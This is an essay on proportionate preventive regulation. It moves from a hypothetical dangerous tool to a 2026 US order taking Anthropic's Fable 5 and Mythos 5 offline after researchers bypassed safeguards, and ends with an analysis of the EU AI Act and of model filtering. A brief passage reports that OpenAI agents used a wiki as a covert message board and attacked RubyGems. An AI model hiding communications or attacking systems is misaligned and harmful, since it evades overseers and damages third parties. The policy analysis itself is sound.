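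According to Zedner, European courts have responded by looking at the substance of a measure rather than its label. Severity and condemnation of the person are both sensible things to consider, but a measure can involve one without the other.

| | Condemns the person | Does not condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | A prison term for breaking the storage rule | Quarantine, or closing a firm that makes an unsafe product |
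| Mild | An official list of irresponsible owners | A licence fee |

The ceiling should apply to everything in the left-hand column, even the list, which costs Greg no money but signals to his neighbours that he has behaved badly. The ceiling doesn't apply to quarantine because, as Gardner said of tobacco taxes, severity alone does not make a measure a punishment. A severe measure that condemns nobody still needs strong evidence and a fair hearing because of its effect on the person. A measure is probably a punishment if officials would keep it in place after the danger had gone, for example if Greg had sold the tool but still had to report to an officer every week.

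Some philosophers accept that preventive injunctions are in effect punishments, and conclude that the state may sometimes punish without proof beyond reasonable doubt. This view is compatible with a limit on the amount of punishment. But if nobody has properly established what a person did, it is hard to say how much punishment they deserve, so the limit offers them little protection.

The division of labour still works fairly well when the risk is only estimated. A legislature can base the storage rule on an estimate, and a court can establish that Greg broke it without knowing how dangerous the tool is. But the estimate does affect how serious his breach is judged to be. If the true chance of misuse is 1 in 1,000 and the legislature assumed 1 in 100, the fine may be ten times too high. It seems right to set penalties from the lower end of the estimated range, even if the rule is based on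 the average or the upper end.

### Responsibility for a threat

The ethics of self-defence combines the standards more closely, because what someone may do to an attacker depends on both the attacker's conduct and the harm that defence would prevent. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan distinguishes deserving a harm from being liable to it. A person is liable to a harm if she has forfeited her right against it, so inflicting it does not wrong her. On his account, she forfeits that right by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to someone else.

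Suppose a woman maliciously sends a trolley towards five people and stands on a footbridge to watch. Pushing her onto the track would stop it. Most people think it is wrong to push an innocent bystander, but McMahan thinks it is permissible to push her, because someone has to die as a result of what she did and justice requires that it be her. Whether she deserves to die is a separate question. If the trolley were certain to stop by itself, she might deserve just as much punishment, but she would not be liable to be harmed, because harming her would protect nobody.

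This distinction leads to two requirements of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits the harm done to people who are liable to some harm. McMahan's example in *Proportionate Defense* is killing someone when that is the only way to avoid a vicious pinch, which would be far too much harm. Wide proportionality limits the harm done to people who do not deserve it, are not liable to it and have not consented to it. Harming them is permissible only to prevent a substantially greater harm to others. An execution can therefore be disproportionate in the wide sense because of the grief it causes the prisoner's children, even if he deserves to die.

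Suppose a thief has taken Greg's tool and is about to do 2 million dollars of damage. The maker can stop him only by switching off every tool in the same batch for a day, which costs each owner 1,000 dollars. Greg is liable to bear his loss because he made the theft easy. Nadia and 499 other careful owners are not liable, so their combined loss of 500,000 dollars must satisfy wide proportionality. It probably does, because the damage prevented is four times as large. If the batch had 3,000 careful owners, the switch-off would cost them more than the damage it prevented, and Greg's recklessness would not make it permissible.

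McMahan allows liability and lesser-evil justifications to be combined. If an attacker is liable to some harm but only a greater harm will stop him, the excess may be permissible as the lesser evil. Exceeding narrow proportionality can therefore be permissible, but exceeding wide proportionality is always wrong. Even when a harm is permissible, people who were not liable to it may be owed compensation, as quarantined people are.

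### Can a careful owner be liable?

On McMahan's account, responsibility does not require blame. In his example, a driver maintains her car and drives carefully, but the car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by destroying it with a grenade. McMahan thinks she is liable to be killed, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a tiny risk of killing someone. By contrast, a man who flips a light switch and, through a freak series of coincidences, sets off a lightning flash next door is not responsible for the danger to his neighbour.

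The two cases are harder to separate than they look. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, points out that the harm would surprise both people and is conceivable in both cases. She suggests that an activity imposes a foreseeable risk if it is permissible only for people who follow certain duties of care. Driving meets this condition because drivers must, for example, maintain their brakes, whereas turning on a light requires no precautions. The harm must also be one that the duties guard against, so a driver whose engine noise fatally startles a heart patient is not responsible for the death.

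On this definition, Nadia knowingly takes a small risk with other people's property, because a thief may get into her safe. If he does, and either she or his victim must bear the loss, her choice to own the tool is a reason for her to bear it, though not a reason to blame her. Her liability also depends on who else is responsible. McMahan holds that when an indivisible harm must fall on one of two responsible people, it should fall on the more responsible one. If the police can stop the thief at his own expense, or make him pay afterwards, Nadia is not liable to any harm.

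Burri doubts that responsibility without blame is enough even then. She argues that it is fair to make people bear the burdens of their choices only if they knew what those burdens would be, if they had fair opportunities to choose otherwise, and if there are independent reasons for assigning the burdens in this way. A hobbyist can easily give up the tool, for example, but a locksmith with no other trade has much less choice. Burri therefore suggests that liability to defensive harm may rest on culpability. She also thinks that a danger nobody has recognised creates no duties of care. So when a danger is only estimated, an owner becomes responsible for it once the evidence is strong and public enough that a reasonable owner would take precautions.

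Jonathan Quong disagrees with McMahan about careful people. In *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, Quong (2013) argues that the limit on defensive harm depends on the stringency of the right the attacker threatens to violate, meaning how hard it would be to justify overriding that right. Stringency depends on the severity of the harm, on how the right reflects its holder's moral status, and on factors such as whether the harm is intended or a side effect. A man who pushes rocks onto a woman in revenge threatens a more stringent right than a man who carelessly dislodges them on a walk. Quong attributes this difference to the kind of wrong, whereas many writers attribute it to degrees of responsibility. On his view, a careful driver violates no right and so is not liable to any defensive harm, and Nadia seems to be in the same position. Greg would be liable to some, though less than the thief,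 who intends the harm.

While criticising degrees of responsibility, Quong constructs a rule that would combine blame and harm in one calculation. The rule requires the outcome with the least total harm, after discounting harm to people responsible for the danger. Suppose each unit of harm to an attacker counts for a tenth. If a broken finger is 10 units and death is 1,000, killing the attacker counts as 100, so you must let him break your finger. But if 1,000 people jointly try to murder you, killing them all counts as 100,000 and your own death counts as 1,000, so you would have to let them kill you. Quong rejects the rule because attackers should not gain protection from their numbers.

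This objection is weaker against the rule as a guide to regulating tools, because the 1,000 murderers threaten only one death in total, whereas each additional owner like Greg adds another 20,000 dollars of expected damage as well as his own burden. The size of the discount still needs a justification, and neither Quong nor anyone else has a way to derive a tenth rather than a half.

Liability is hard to apply when the risk is only estimated. Quong sets uncertainty aside, and McMahan's account requires that harming a person help to avert a threat. About 4,950 of the 5,000 reckless owners will see no misuse of their tools this year. If officials confiscated all the tools, most of the owners would have been liable to nothing on his account, although nobody could have known which ones. Some philosophers think that culpable people can be liable to help avert threats they did not cause, which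 might make these owners liable too. McMahan now accepts that causing a threat is not strictly necessary for liability, but he knows of no plausible account of how far such liability extends.

Officials would need a lesser-evil justification for most of the confiscations, and they would have one, because taking the tools costs their owners about half a million dollars a year and could prevent misuses that do many times as much harm. Wide proportionality still works when harms are uncertain, because officials can apply it to expected harms. It amounts to the expected-harm standard with a margin in favour of innocent people, much like Huemer's condition.

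### Making risk-takers pay

Another approach leaves the tool on sale and makes its owners pay for the harm it causes. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed this for handguns, using strict liability, under which a person pays for harm even if she was not negligent. In *Gun Control* (2000), LaFollette notes that American law already treats owners of dynamite this way. If a thief steals Jones's gun and kills someone during a robbery, Jones would owe compensation. If Jones had stored the gun negligently, a court could add punitive damages. If he had left it in his front yard beside a school playground, he might face criminal charges. States might also require owners to buy insurance, as most do for drivers. DeBrabander, in *In Defense of Gun Control*, a review of LaFollette's later book, calls the insurance requirement rather novel and little discussed.

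The proposal combines the standards by basing compensation on harm and any further penalty on blame. Nadia would pay for damage done with her tool but receive no further penalty, while Greg could owe more. LaFollette admits that some people would have to pay for others' misdeeds, but prefers this to easy access or a total ban. The proposal also meets part of Burri's demand, because owners would know the cost in advance.

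Insurance is necessary because few owners have 2 million dollars, but it weakens the incentive to be careful unless premiums reflect behaviour. If insurers could tell the owners apart, they would charge Nadia about 100 dollars a year and Greg 20,000, before expenses, and Greg would surely give up the tool. If they couldn't, they would charge both owners 200, and Greg would have no financial reason to lock his van.

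Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, responds to LaFollette's book in *Why Gun Control is So Hard* (2019). He notes that the proposal is not new and that failing to register or insure a gun would presumably be a nonviolent offence, which raises the question of what to do with owners who don't comply. Suppose inspectors catch one in ten uninsured owners a year. Insuring is then cheaper than risking a fine only if the fine exceeds ten times the premium, which is 1,000 dollars for Nadia but 200,000 for Greg. Few people would think that failing to insure deserves a fine of 200,000 dollars. But if the culpability standard caps the fine at 1,000, the most dangerous owners have the strongest reason to stay uninsured. Confiscating uninsured tools would help, since it removes the danger and need not punish anyone, but inspectors would have to find the tools first.

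Insurers also need the missing estimates. The earlier calculation used an 80% chance of 20 misuses a year and a 20% chance of 420.

| Misuses a year | Damage | Break-even premium for each owner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $40 million | $40 |
| 100 (the average) | $200 million | $200 |
| 420 | $840 million | $840 |

An insurer that charged everyone 200 dollars would make 160 million if the low estimate were right and lose 640 million if the high one were. It would need enough capital to survive that loss, or it would have to charge more. The average owner values the tool at 100 dollars a year, so most would give it up even at 200 dollars. Compulsory insurance would then work like a ban for everyone except people who needed the tool a great deal. The government could cover losses above some limit, but then taxpayers would bear the part of the risk that nobody can estimate.

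Burri explains why better data would only partly solve this. In her example, the risk an experienced owner poses by walking a gentle dog depends on whether we compare the owner with last year's experienced dog walkers or with those of the past decade, and no group is uniquely right. Insurers can pick a workable group, as they do for drivers, but a premium is a price for belonging to that group and doesn't establish the risk Nadia herself poses.

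Strict liability without insurance needs no advance estimate, because courts award compensation after the harm has happened. After a few years, insurers could tell from the claims whether misuses were nearer 20 or 420 and set premiums accordingly. This works for harms that are fairly frequent and small enough for money to cover. It fails if the danger is a single disaster costing more than the owners and their insurers have, because people would have only the estimate before the disaster and too little money to compensate the victims afterwards.

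### Light checks for all and heavier limits for some

Graded access places a light burden on everyone and adds heavier ones only for people whose own conduct gives a reason for them. Nadia and Greg would both need a licence. If Greg were reported for lending the tool to strangers, he would also have to keep it in supervised storage. After a second report, he might lose it for some years.

A restriction can rest on blame or on prediction, and it is often unclear which. Most American jurisdictions bar people convicted of serious crimes from ever owning a gun. LaFollette is not convinced that they forfeited the right by their crimes, because released prisoners who have finished parole regain their other rights, including protection against unlawful searches. The bar also covers people whose crimes did not involve guns, and it lasts for life, whereas drunk drivers get their licences back. He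 concludes that the bar rests on a prediction that these people are riskier as a group, although most of them would probably harm nobody.

That concession leads to the main objection, that past conduct predicts poorly. Suppose officials use reports of lost or carelessly lent tools to flag 60% of reckless owners and 1% of careful ones, the latter usually after a burglary. They would flag 3,000 people like Greg and 9,950 like Nadia. Fewer than a quarter of those flagged would be reckless, and even among the reckless, 99 in 100 would see no misuse that year. The other 2,000 reckless owners would not be flagged, and about 70 of the 100 misuses would involve tools whose owners had a clean record.

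Supervised storage could still be worthwhile in terms of expected harm. If it cost each flagged owner 500 dollars a year and halved misuse of their tools, it would prevent about 30 million dollars of damage at a total cost of 6.5 million. But Nadia, after her burglary, could fairly object to paying 500 dollars because her record resembles Greg's. A hearing would give her the chance to show that she had locked the safe. If hearings cleared most owners like her, the remaining burden would fall mainly on people who had broken a duty that applied to everybody.

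For those people, the weakness of the prediction matters less. Officials need only claim that Greg failed to take the care his access depended on, not that his tool will cause damage. His conduct makes him eligible for a heavier limit, and the expected harm determines how heavy it may be. This is close to Duff's reason for accepting that the state may take away a bad driver's licence. This reasoning also suggests that the limit should end after a period of good conduct, and that officials should not impose it because of facts such as age or postcode, however well those facts predict harm.

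Graded access therefore still works with an uncertain estimate if the trigger is proven conduct. The estimate is still needed to set the light checks, which must address the 70 misuses that no record would have predicted. When the harm is so large that even one misuse would be intolerable, waiting for a person's first misuse offers little protection, and most of the burden must fall on people like Nadia.

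## When is it proportionate to withdraw an AI model already in use?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, used graded access when it released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking, and Anthropic offered it to the public. Three days later, an order from the US government led to both models going offline for everybody. No government had previously banned an advanced model made by one of its own companies, according to the AFP news agency in Japan Today.

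### The order and how it ended

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with the White House about something else, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

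Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and one called export controls "a last resort", according to a summary of a Politico report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People at Anthropic say the government phoned at about 1 p.m., gave them 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a threat to national security without explaining it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass. A person briefed on the conversations denied this, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

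At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. An official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Amodei rang Lutnick to say the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The order was formally an export control, but Lutnick intended a withdrawal, so it is fair to judge it as one.

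Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg, which also read the letter, reported that he cited laws allowing export controls but did not explain why these ones were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass and the order.

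Some officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, as Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026). The order asked companies to let the government review their most advanced models before release, but the review was voluntary. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The Commerce Department had tested Fable beforehand without finding significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

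Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the National Security Agency (NSA) told them their first changes were not good enough, according to the official who spoke to Axios. On 26 June a letter from Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies but did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

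### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, said the method had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported tests on several weaker models. Some could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw.

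Anthropic's word alone would not settle the matter, because it had a great deal to lose. Investors had just valued it at 965 billion dollars, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Katie Moussouris, a respected expert who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and judged that the researchers had got Fable to do ordinary defensive work. However, Anthropic had given her the report and asked for her help. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), officials responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", which did not address her findings.

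Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also saw the research. He wrote that it contained "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction, as Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter he organised against the order. Most of them had not seen the report, and they want the best tools for their own work defending computer systems. But their main factual claim, that other models can do the same things, is easy to check, and Anthropic's tests support it. Several officials, who had no reason to help Anthropic, also told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the abilities that the document presented as alarming.

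The government's defenders can accept all of this and still worry that a bypass which produced something trivial once might produce something terrible the next time. Fable is Mythos with safeguards added, and Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi reports a version of this argument: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the escape is still worrying. He thinks the bear never got out, because Fable had done only what its makers intended.

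He also proposes an experiment that would settle the point. One group would use Fable and the bypass to attack real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Another group would attack the same software using GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Neither group would be told where the flaw is. If the first group did better, the bypass would add to what hackers can already do. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but he did not describe the results. The NSA's view is also uncertain. The New York Times reported that the agency took no part in the decision of 12 June, while the Washington Post reported that it had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

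### Who was to blame?

The order fails the culpability standard because nearly all of Fable's users had done nothing wrong. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", although far fewer can have used it in three days. Researchers had found the bypass while testing, and Anthropic knew of no case in which a bypass had caused harm. Lutnick's letter also distinguished people by nationality rather than conduct. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, pointed out that a Canadian permanent resident of the United States could no longer use the model, although American policy allowed the sale of AI chips to China.

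This objection does not settle the matter, because the order did not condemn any users. Officials did blame the company, however. One told Axios that Anthropic knew someone might bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that nothing would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

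Anthropic knew of this risk, and had written at launch that perfect resistance to bypasses was probably impossible for any company. But taking a known risk is blameworthy only if done without due care, and Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch and had let government and private testers attack them. If releasing a model with imperfect safeguards was blameworthy, every large developer was equally to blame. However, The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes that Amodei warned in 2023 that a bypass "could be life or death" once models had enough scientific knowledge. Officials who took his warnings literally could understandably have expected him to treat any bypass as an emergency.

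A bigger worry is that the order may have been partly a penalty. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some limits on exporting AI may be warranted, doubted that objective security concerns were the motive, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The evidence that the order was a punishment is mixed. Lutnick lifted the controls after the agencies accepted the fix, which suggests a real safety purpose. But a source told Axios that if no technical solution was found, the dispute might come down to fixing Anthropic's attitude. Attitude has some bearing on safety, since a careless developer is more likely to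 miss the next problem, but it is a poor reason to keep a product from its customers.

### Aim and suitability

Preventing cyberattacks and keeping powerful hacking tools from hostile armies are both legitimate aims, so the order passes the first step of the legal test. Suitability depends on what people could do with other tools once Fable is withdrawn. Suppose hackers using the bypass would have carried out 40 successful attacks in a year, and would have managed 36 of them with another model. Withdrawing Fable prevents 4 attacks. An official who weighs all 40 against the burden on users overstates the benefit by a factor of ten.

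An administration official told Axios that the government left other models alone because none of them reached the level of Mythos. That would justify treating them differently if the bypass had given people abilities at that level. Stamos says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that it had not, because only the restricted Mythos models could turn a flaw into a complete automated attack. If he is right, the order was arbitrary in the same way as the British one against Bank Mellat. The signatories of the open letter added that Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the White House, and the US Commerce Department cannot withdraw that model because it is Chinese.

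The order is more suitable if its purpose was to keep Mythos itself from China. But Anthropic already barred users in China, and the foreign company that had worried officials was a partner with special access to an earlier Mythos model. A source says Anthropic promptly cut off that access when asked. Withdrawing Fable from the public did not restrict partners with such access.

Export law was also an odd tool for this restriction. Read literally, the letter covered only foreigners, and an American criminal would have lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell him apart from one. Experts disagree about whether the law allowed the order. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed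 the power for models that people use over the internet. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls assume something crosses a border, but the model stays on American servers and foreigners only get the use of it. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, disagrees in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She notes that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and thinks an advanced AI model is exactly the kind of thing they exist to govern. Anthropic complied with the order, and the legal question was still open when the order was lifted.

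### Was a milder measure available?

The clearest alternative to withdrawal is the one that ended the dispute, a new filter trained by Anthropic. Anthropic says it blocks the method Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not show how well Fable would resist a new method. Users whose requests are blocked get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic has not said how much more often.

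This filter did not exist on 12 June, so it could have shortened the order but not replaced it that night. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release. The government could have done so, since it knew about the launch in advance and tested the model. Its failure to ask doesn't reduce the danger, but it weakens the claim that a sudden shutdown was the only choice.

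The two sides contradict each other on whether Anthropic refused a fix that afternoon, which matters a great deal here. If Amodei did refuse, officials had reason to think that nothing milder would work, but if he only asked what the problem was, they had not yet tried anything milder. It is also unclear what would have satisfied them. According to press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think is impossible. A condition that no developer can meet turns a suspension into a permanent ban, though officials evidently settled for less. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, in which CAISI was still rejecting Anthropic's changes in mid-June. CAISI's own assessment would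 help settle the matter.

Including Mythos 5 is the least defensible part of the order. Selected partners were using it to repair their own systems, and the complaint about Fable's safeguards had little to do with those partners. A few weeks before, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and it was angry mainly because Anthropic had then added about 50 more. Officials could have held the company to the approved list, and two weeks later, on 26 June, they did something very similar.

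### The case for a short suspension

Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because a quick suspension is cautious: it stops the possible harm before officials argue about the technical merits. Even thezvi, who thinks the order was a blunder, believes the White House must be able to demand that a model go offline for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. Speed matters because a hacker who finds a flaw in one afternoon can use it for months, even if the safeguards are restored a week later.

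In an invented example, officials see a 20% chance that a bypass gives hackers something new, in which case they will do 200 million dollars of damage a day. Switching the model off costs its users 30 million on the first day, because their work stops without warning, and 15 million on each later day, once they have found substitutes. A three-day suspension costs 60 million and prevents 120 million in expected damage, so it is worthwhile. If tests during those three days cut the probability to 2%, each further day would cost 15 million and prevent 4 million in expected damage, and officials should restore the model. If the tests instead raised the probability to 60%, each further day would prevent 120 million and the model should stay off. In this example, the suspension should continue only while the probability is above 7.5%, the point at which the expected daily damage equals the daily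 cost to users.

This reasoning supports keeping Fable offline for the first weekend far better than for the two weeks that followed. On 12 June officials had a worrying report from a credible company, and they could not yet know whether the bypass would lead to anything worse. By 15 June Moussouris had published her review and Stamos had explained what Fable could not do. On 19 June Axios published an interview in which Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, but that "a week ago, maybe" it had been. Fable stayed offline for eleven more days. The official who spoke to Axios would say that the fix was not ready until then, but that justifies the delay only if the government's tests had found that the bypass let hackers do something they could not already do.

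Nobody has published the numbers needed to do the calculation properly, but the losses were certainly not trivial. In an early test that Anthropic publicised, the payments company Stripe used Fable to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers over two months. When the model was withdrawn, developers' automated work stopped halfway and companies switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). That switch worked against the government's own aim, as did the loss of access for people who repair software, who had been racing to fix flaws before hackers could find them with AI. The British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards, also lost access.

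Even a short suspension of an AI model can cause harm that a short suspension of a medicine often does not. When a model runs unattended inside other people's software, stopping it does most of the damage in the first hours. A day's notice would let users finish or save their work, but it would also give a hacker a day to use the bypass. Officials who think a danger is urgent will therefore refuse to give notice, and they should then be more willing to end the suspension quickly. Lutnick's controls applied "until further notice". A limit of seven days, renewable only if the government gave its evidence to Anthropic and an independent reviewer, would have protected the public just as well on 12 June and required the government to justify a second week.

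### The limit on GPT-5.6

The government treated the next powerful model, GPT-5.6, differently. At the government's request, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released it on 26 June only as a preview for partners the administration had approved, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. GPT-5.6 was still on hold on 3 July, after both of Anthropic's models had returned.

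Limiting a model before release is much easier to justify than withdrawing it later, for the same reasons that refusing a new drug is easier than withdrawing an old one. Nobody's work depended on GPT-5.6 yet. Releasing it to a few partners first also produces evidence about its risks while few people are exposed to them, and partly addresses the complaint that officials had singled out Anthropic.

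The arrangement's weakness is that outsiders cannot examine it. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order for a court to review and the government did not have to give reasons. The executive order of 2 June gave officials no formal role in approving releases, but refusing would have been risky for a company that had just watched Anthropic lose its best product for two weeks. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had already described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". A voluntary limit may well be proportionate, but without published reasons only the officials and the company can judge whether it is.

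### The European procedure

Much of the criticism of the Fable order concerned procedure. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, accepted that national security requires discretion but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process". Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear rules. The European Union already has such a statute, the AI Act. The European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models came into force on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four relevant articles of the Act.

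| | US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Phone calls, after reports from other companies | Article 91: formal requests for documents and information |
| Testing | Before release, and again after the warning; results unpublished | Article 92: the Commission may evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| The company's chance to respond | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Usually a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding |
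| Possible measures | A licence for every foreign user | Article 93: meet legal duties, reduce risks, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it |
| Penalties | Criminal and civil | Article 101: fines |

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could therefore pay up to 300 million, and one with 200 million up to 15 million. The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. European drug regulators had little power of this kind in the case of the slimming drugs.

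The dialogue makes the necessity step part of the procedure. A company that offers a new filter gives the Commission a milder alternative to consider before it orders a withdrawal, and the Commission can rely on a binding commitment more than on a promise. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a very similar settlement in June, but they negotiated it while the model was already offline.

The Commission first spoke publicly of using its strongest powers in response to a different sort of danger, the behaviour of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September researchers described an attack by OpenAI agents, the previous May, on RubyGems, a public library of software. Asked by a journalist that day what the Commission could do about the agents, its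 spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that companies should get their advanced models under control and that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely. In its first six weeks with the new powers, the Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, mostly ones that were not already talking to its AI Office.

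When a model causes harm by its own actions, there may be no misuser to blame. The objection that most users are innocent is then somewhat weaker, because innocent users may be giving the tasks that lead to the harm. The availability of comparable tools is also a weaker argument against withdrawal, because an attack by one company's agents might not happen if that company's model were offline. In that case, withdrawal would prevent most of the harm it was aimed at, but it would still have to be better than the milder option of removing the agents' access to the systems they had attacked.

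A structured dialogue takes time, which is a serious drawback if somebody is using a bypass in the meantime. The American order was at least fast. A regulator could combine speed with dialogue by ordering a suspension of a few days on reasonable suspicion, and holding the dialogue before extending it. Neither step would help much with a model that people had already downloaded.

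## When should a model be retrained or limited instead of withdrawn?

Withdrawal takes a model away from everyone, including people who use it safely. A developer or regulator who thinks a model is dangerous can usually choose a milder measure. The table lists the main measures, roughly in order of the total burden they impose. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

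| Measure | Who bears the cost | Reversible? | What the decision maker must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | The account holder | Yes, on appeal | Whether this person misused the model |
| Filtering requests | Everyone whose request looks dangerous | Yes | How often requests of a given kind lead to harm |
| Vetted access | People who cannot prove who they are or why they need the model | Yes | How dangerous an ability is in a stranger's hands |
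| Retraining | The developer, and users whose tasks the new version does worse | Yes, if the old weights survive | What causes the behaviour, and whether training will remove it |
| Returning to an earlier version | Everyone who benefited from the update | Yes | Whether the new version is worse than the old one |
| Retirement | Users who depend on this model | Yes, if the weights survive | Whether the model does more harm than its replacement |
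| Deletion | The developer and all users | No | Whether anyone could ever use the model safely |

The order is rough, for much the same reason as the Nuffield Council's ladder. Closing one account barely affects the public, but a programmer who loses hers by mistake may lose her livelihood. Users lose nothing from retraining if the new version is as good as the old one.

Banning an account fits the culpability standard best because it responds to what one person did, and it requires no estimate of total misuse. But a persistent misuser can open another account, and a ban comes too late if the first misuse is catastrophic. Developers therefore also use measures that burden people who have done nothing wrong.

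### Filtering and the safety margin

Fable 5's filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are small AI systems that check requests and answers. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, at launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic tells users whenever a filter diverts their request to a weaker model.

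Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk "dual use" requests, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, are part of the work of both security testers and attackers. Low-risk requests include scanning systems that are open to the public, and benign requests include fixing a known bug. The filters should block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, and Anthropic calls these extra blocks a "safety margin".

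A developer may have good reason to divert requests that are probably harmless. In decision theory, the threshold for diverting a request is C / (C + M), where C is the harm of diverting a harmless request and M is the harm of letting a dangerous one through. If M is 100,000 times C, the developer should divert any request with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Nearly all the requests near that threshold will be harmless, but diverting them is justified if the ratio is right.

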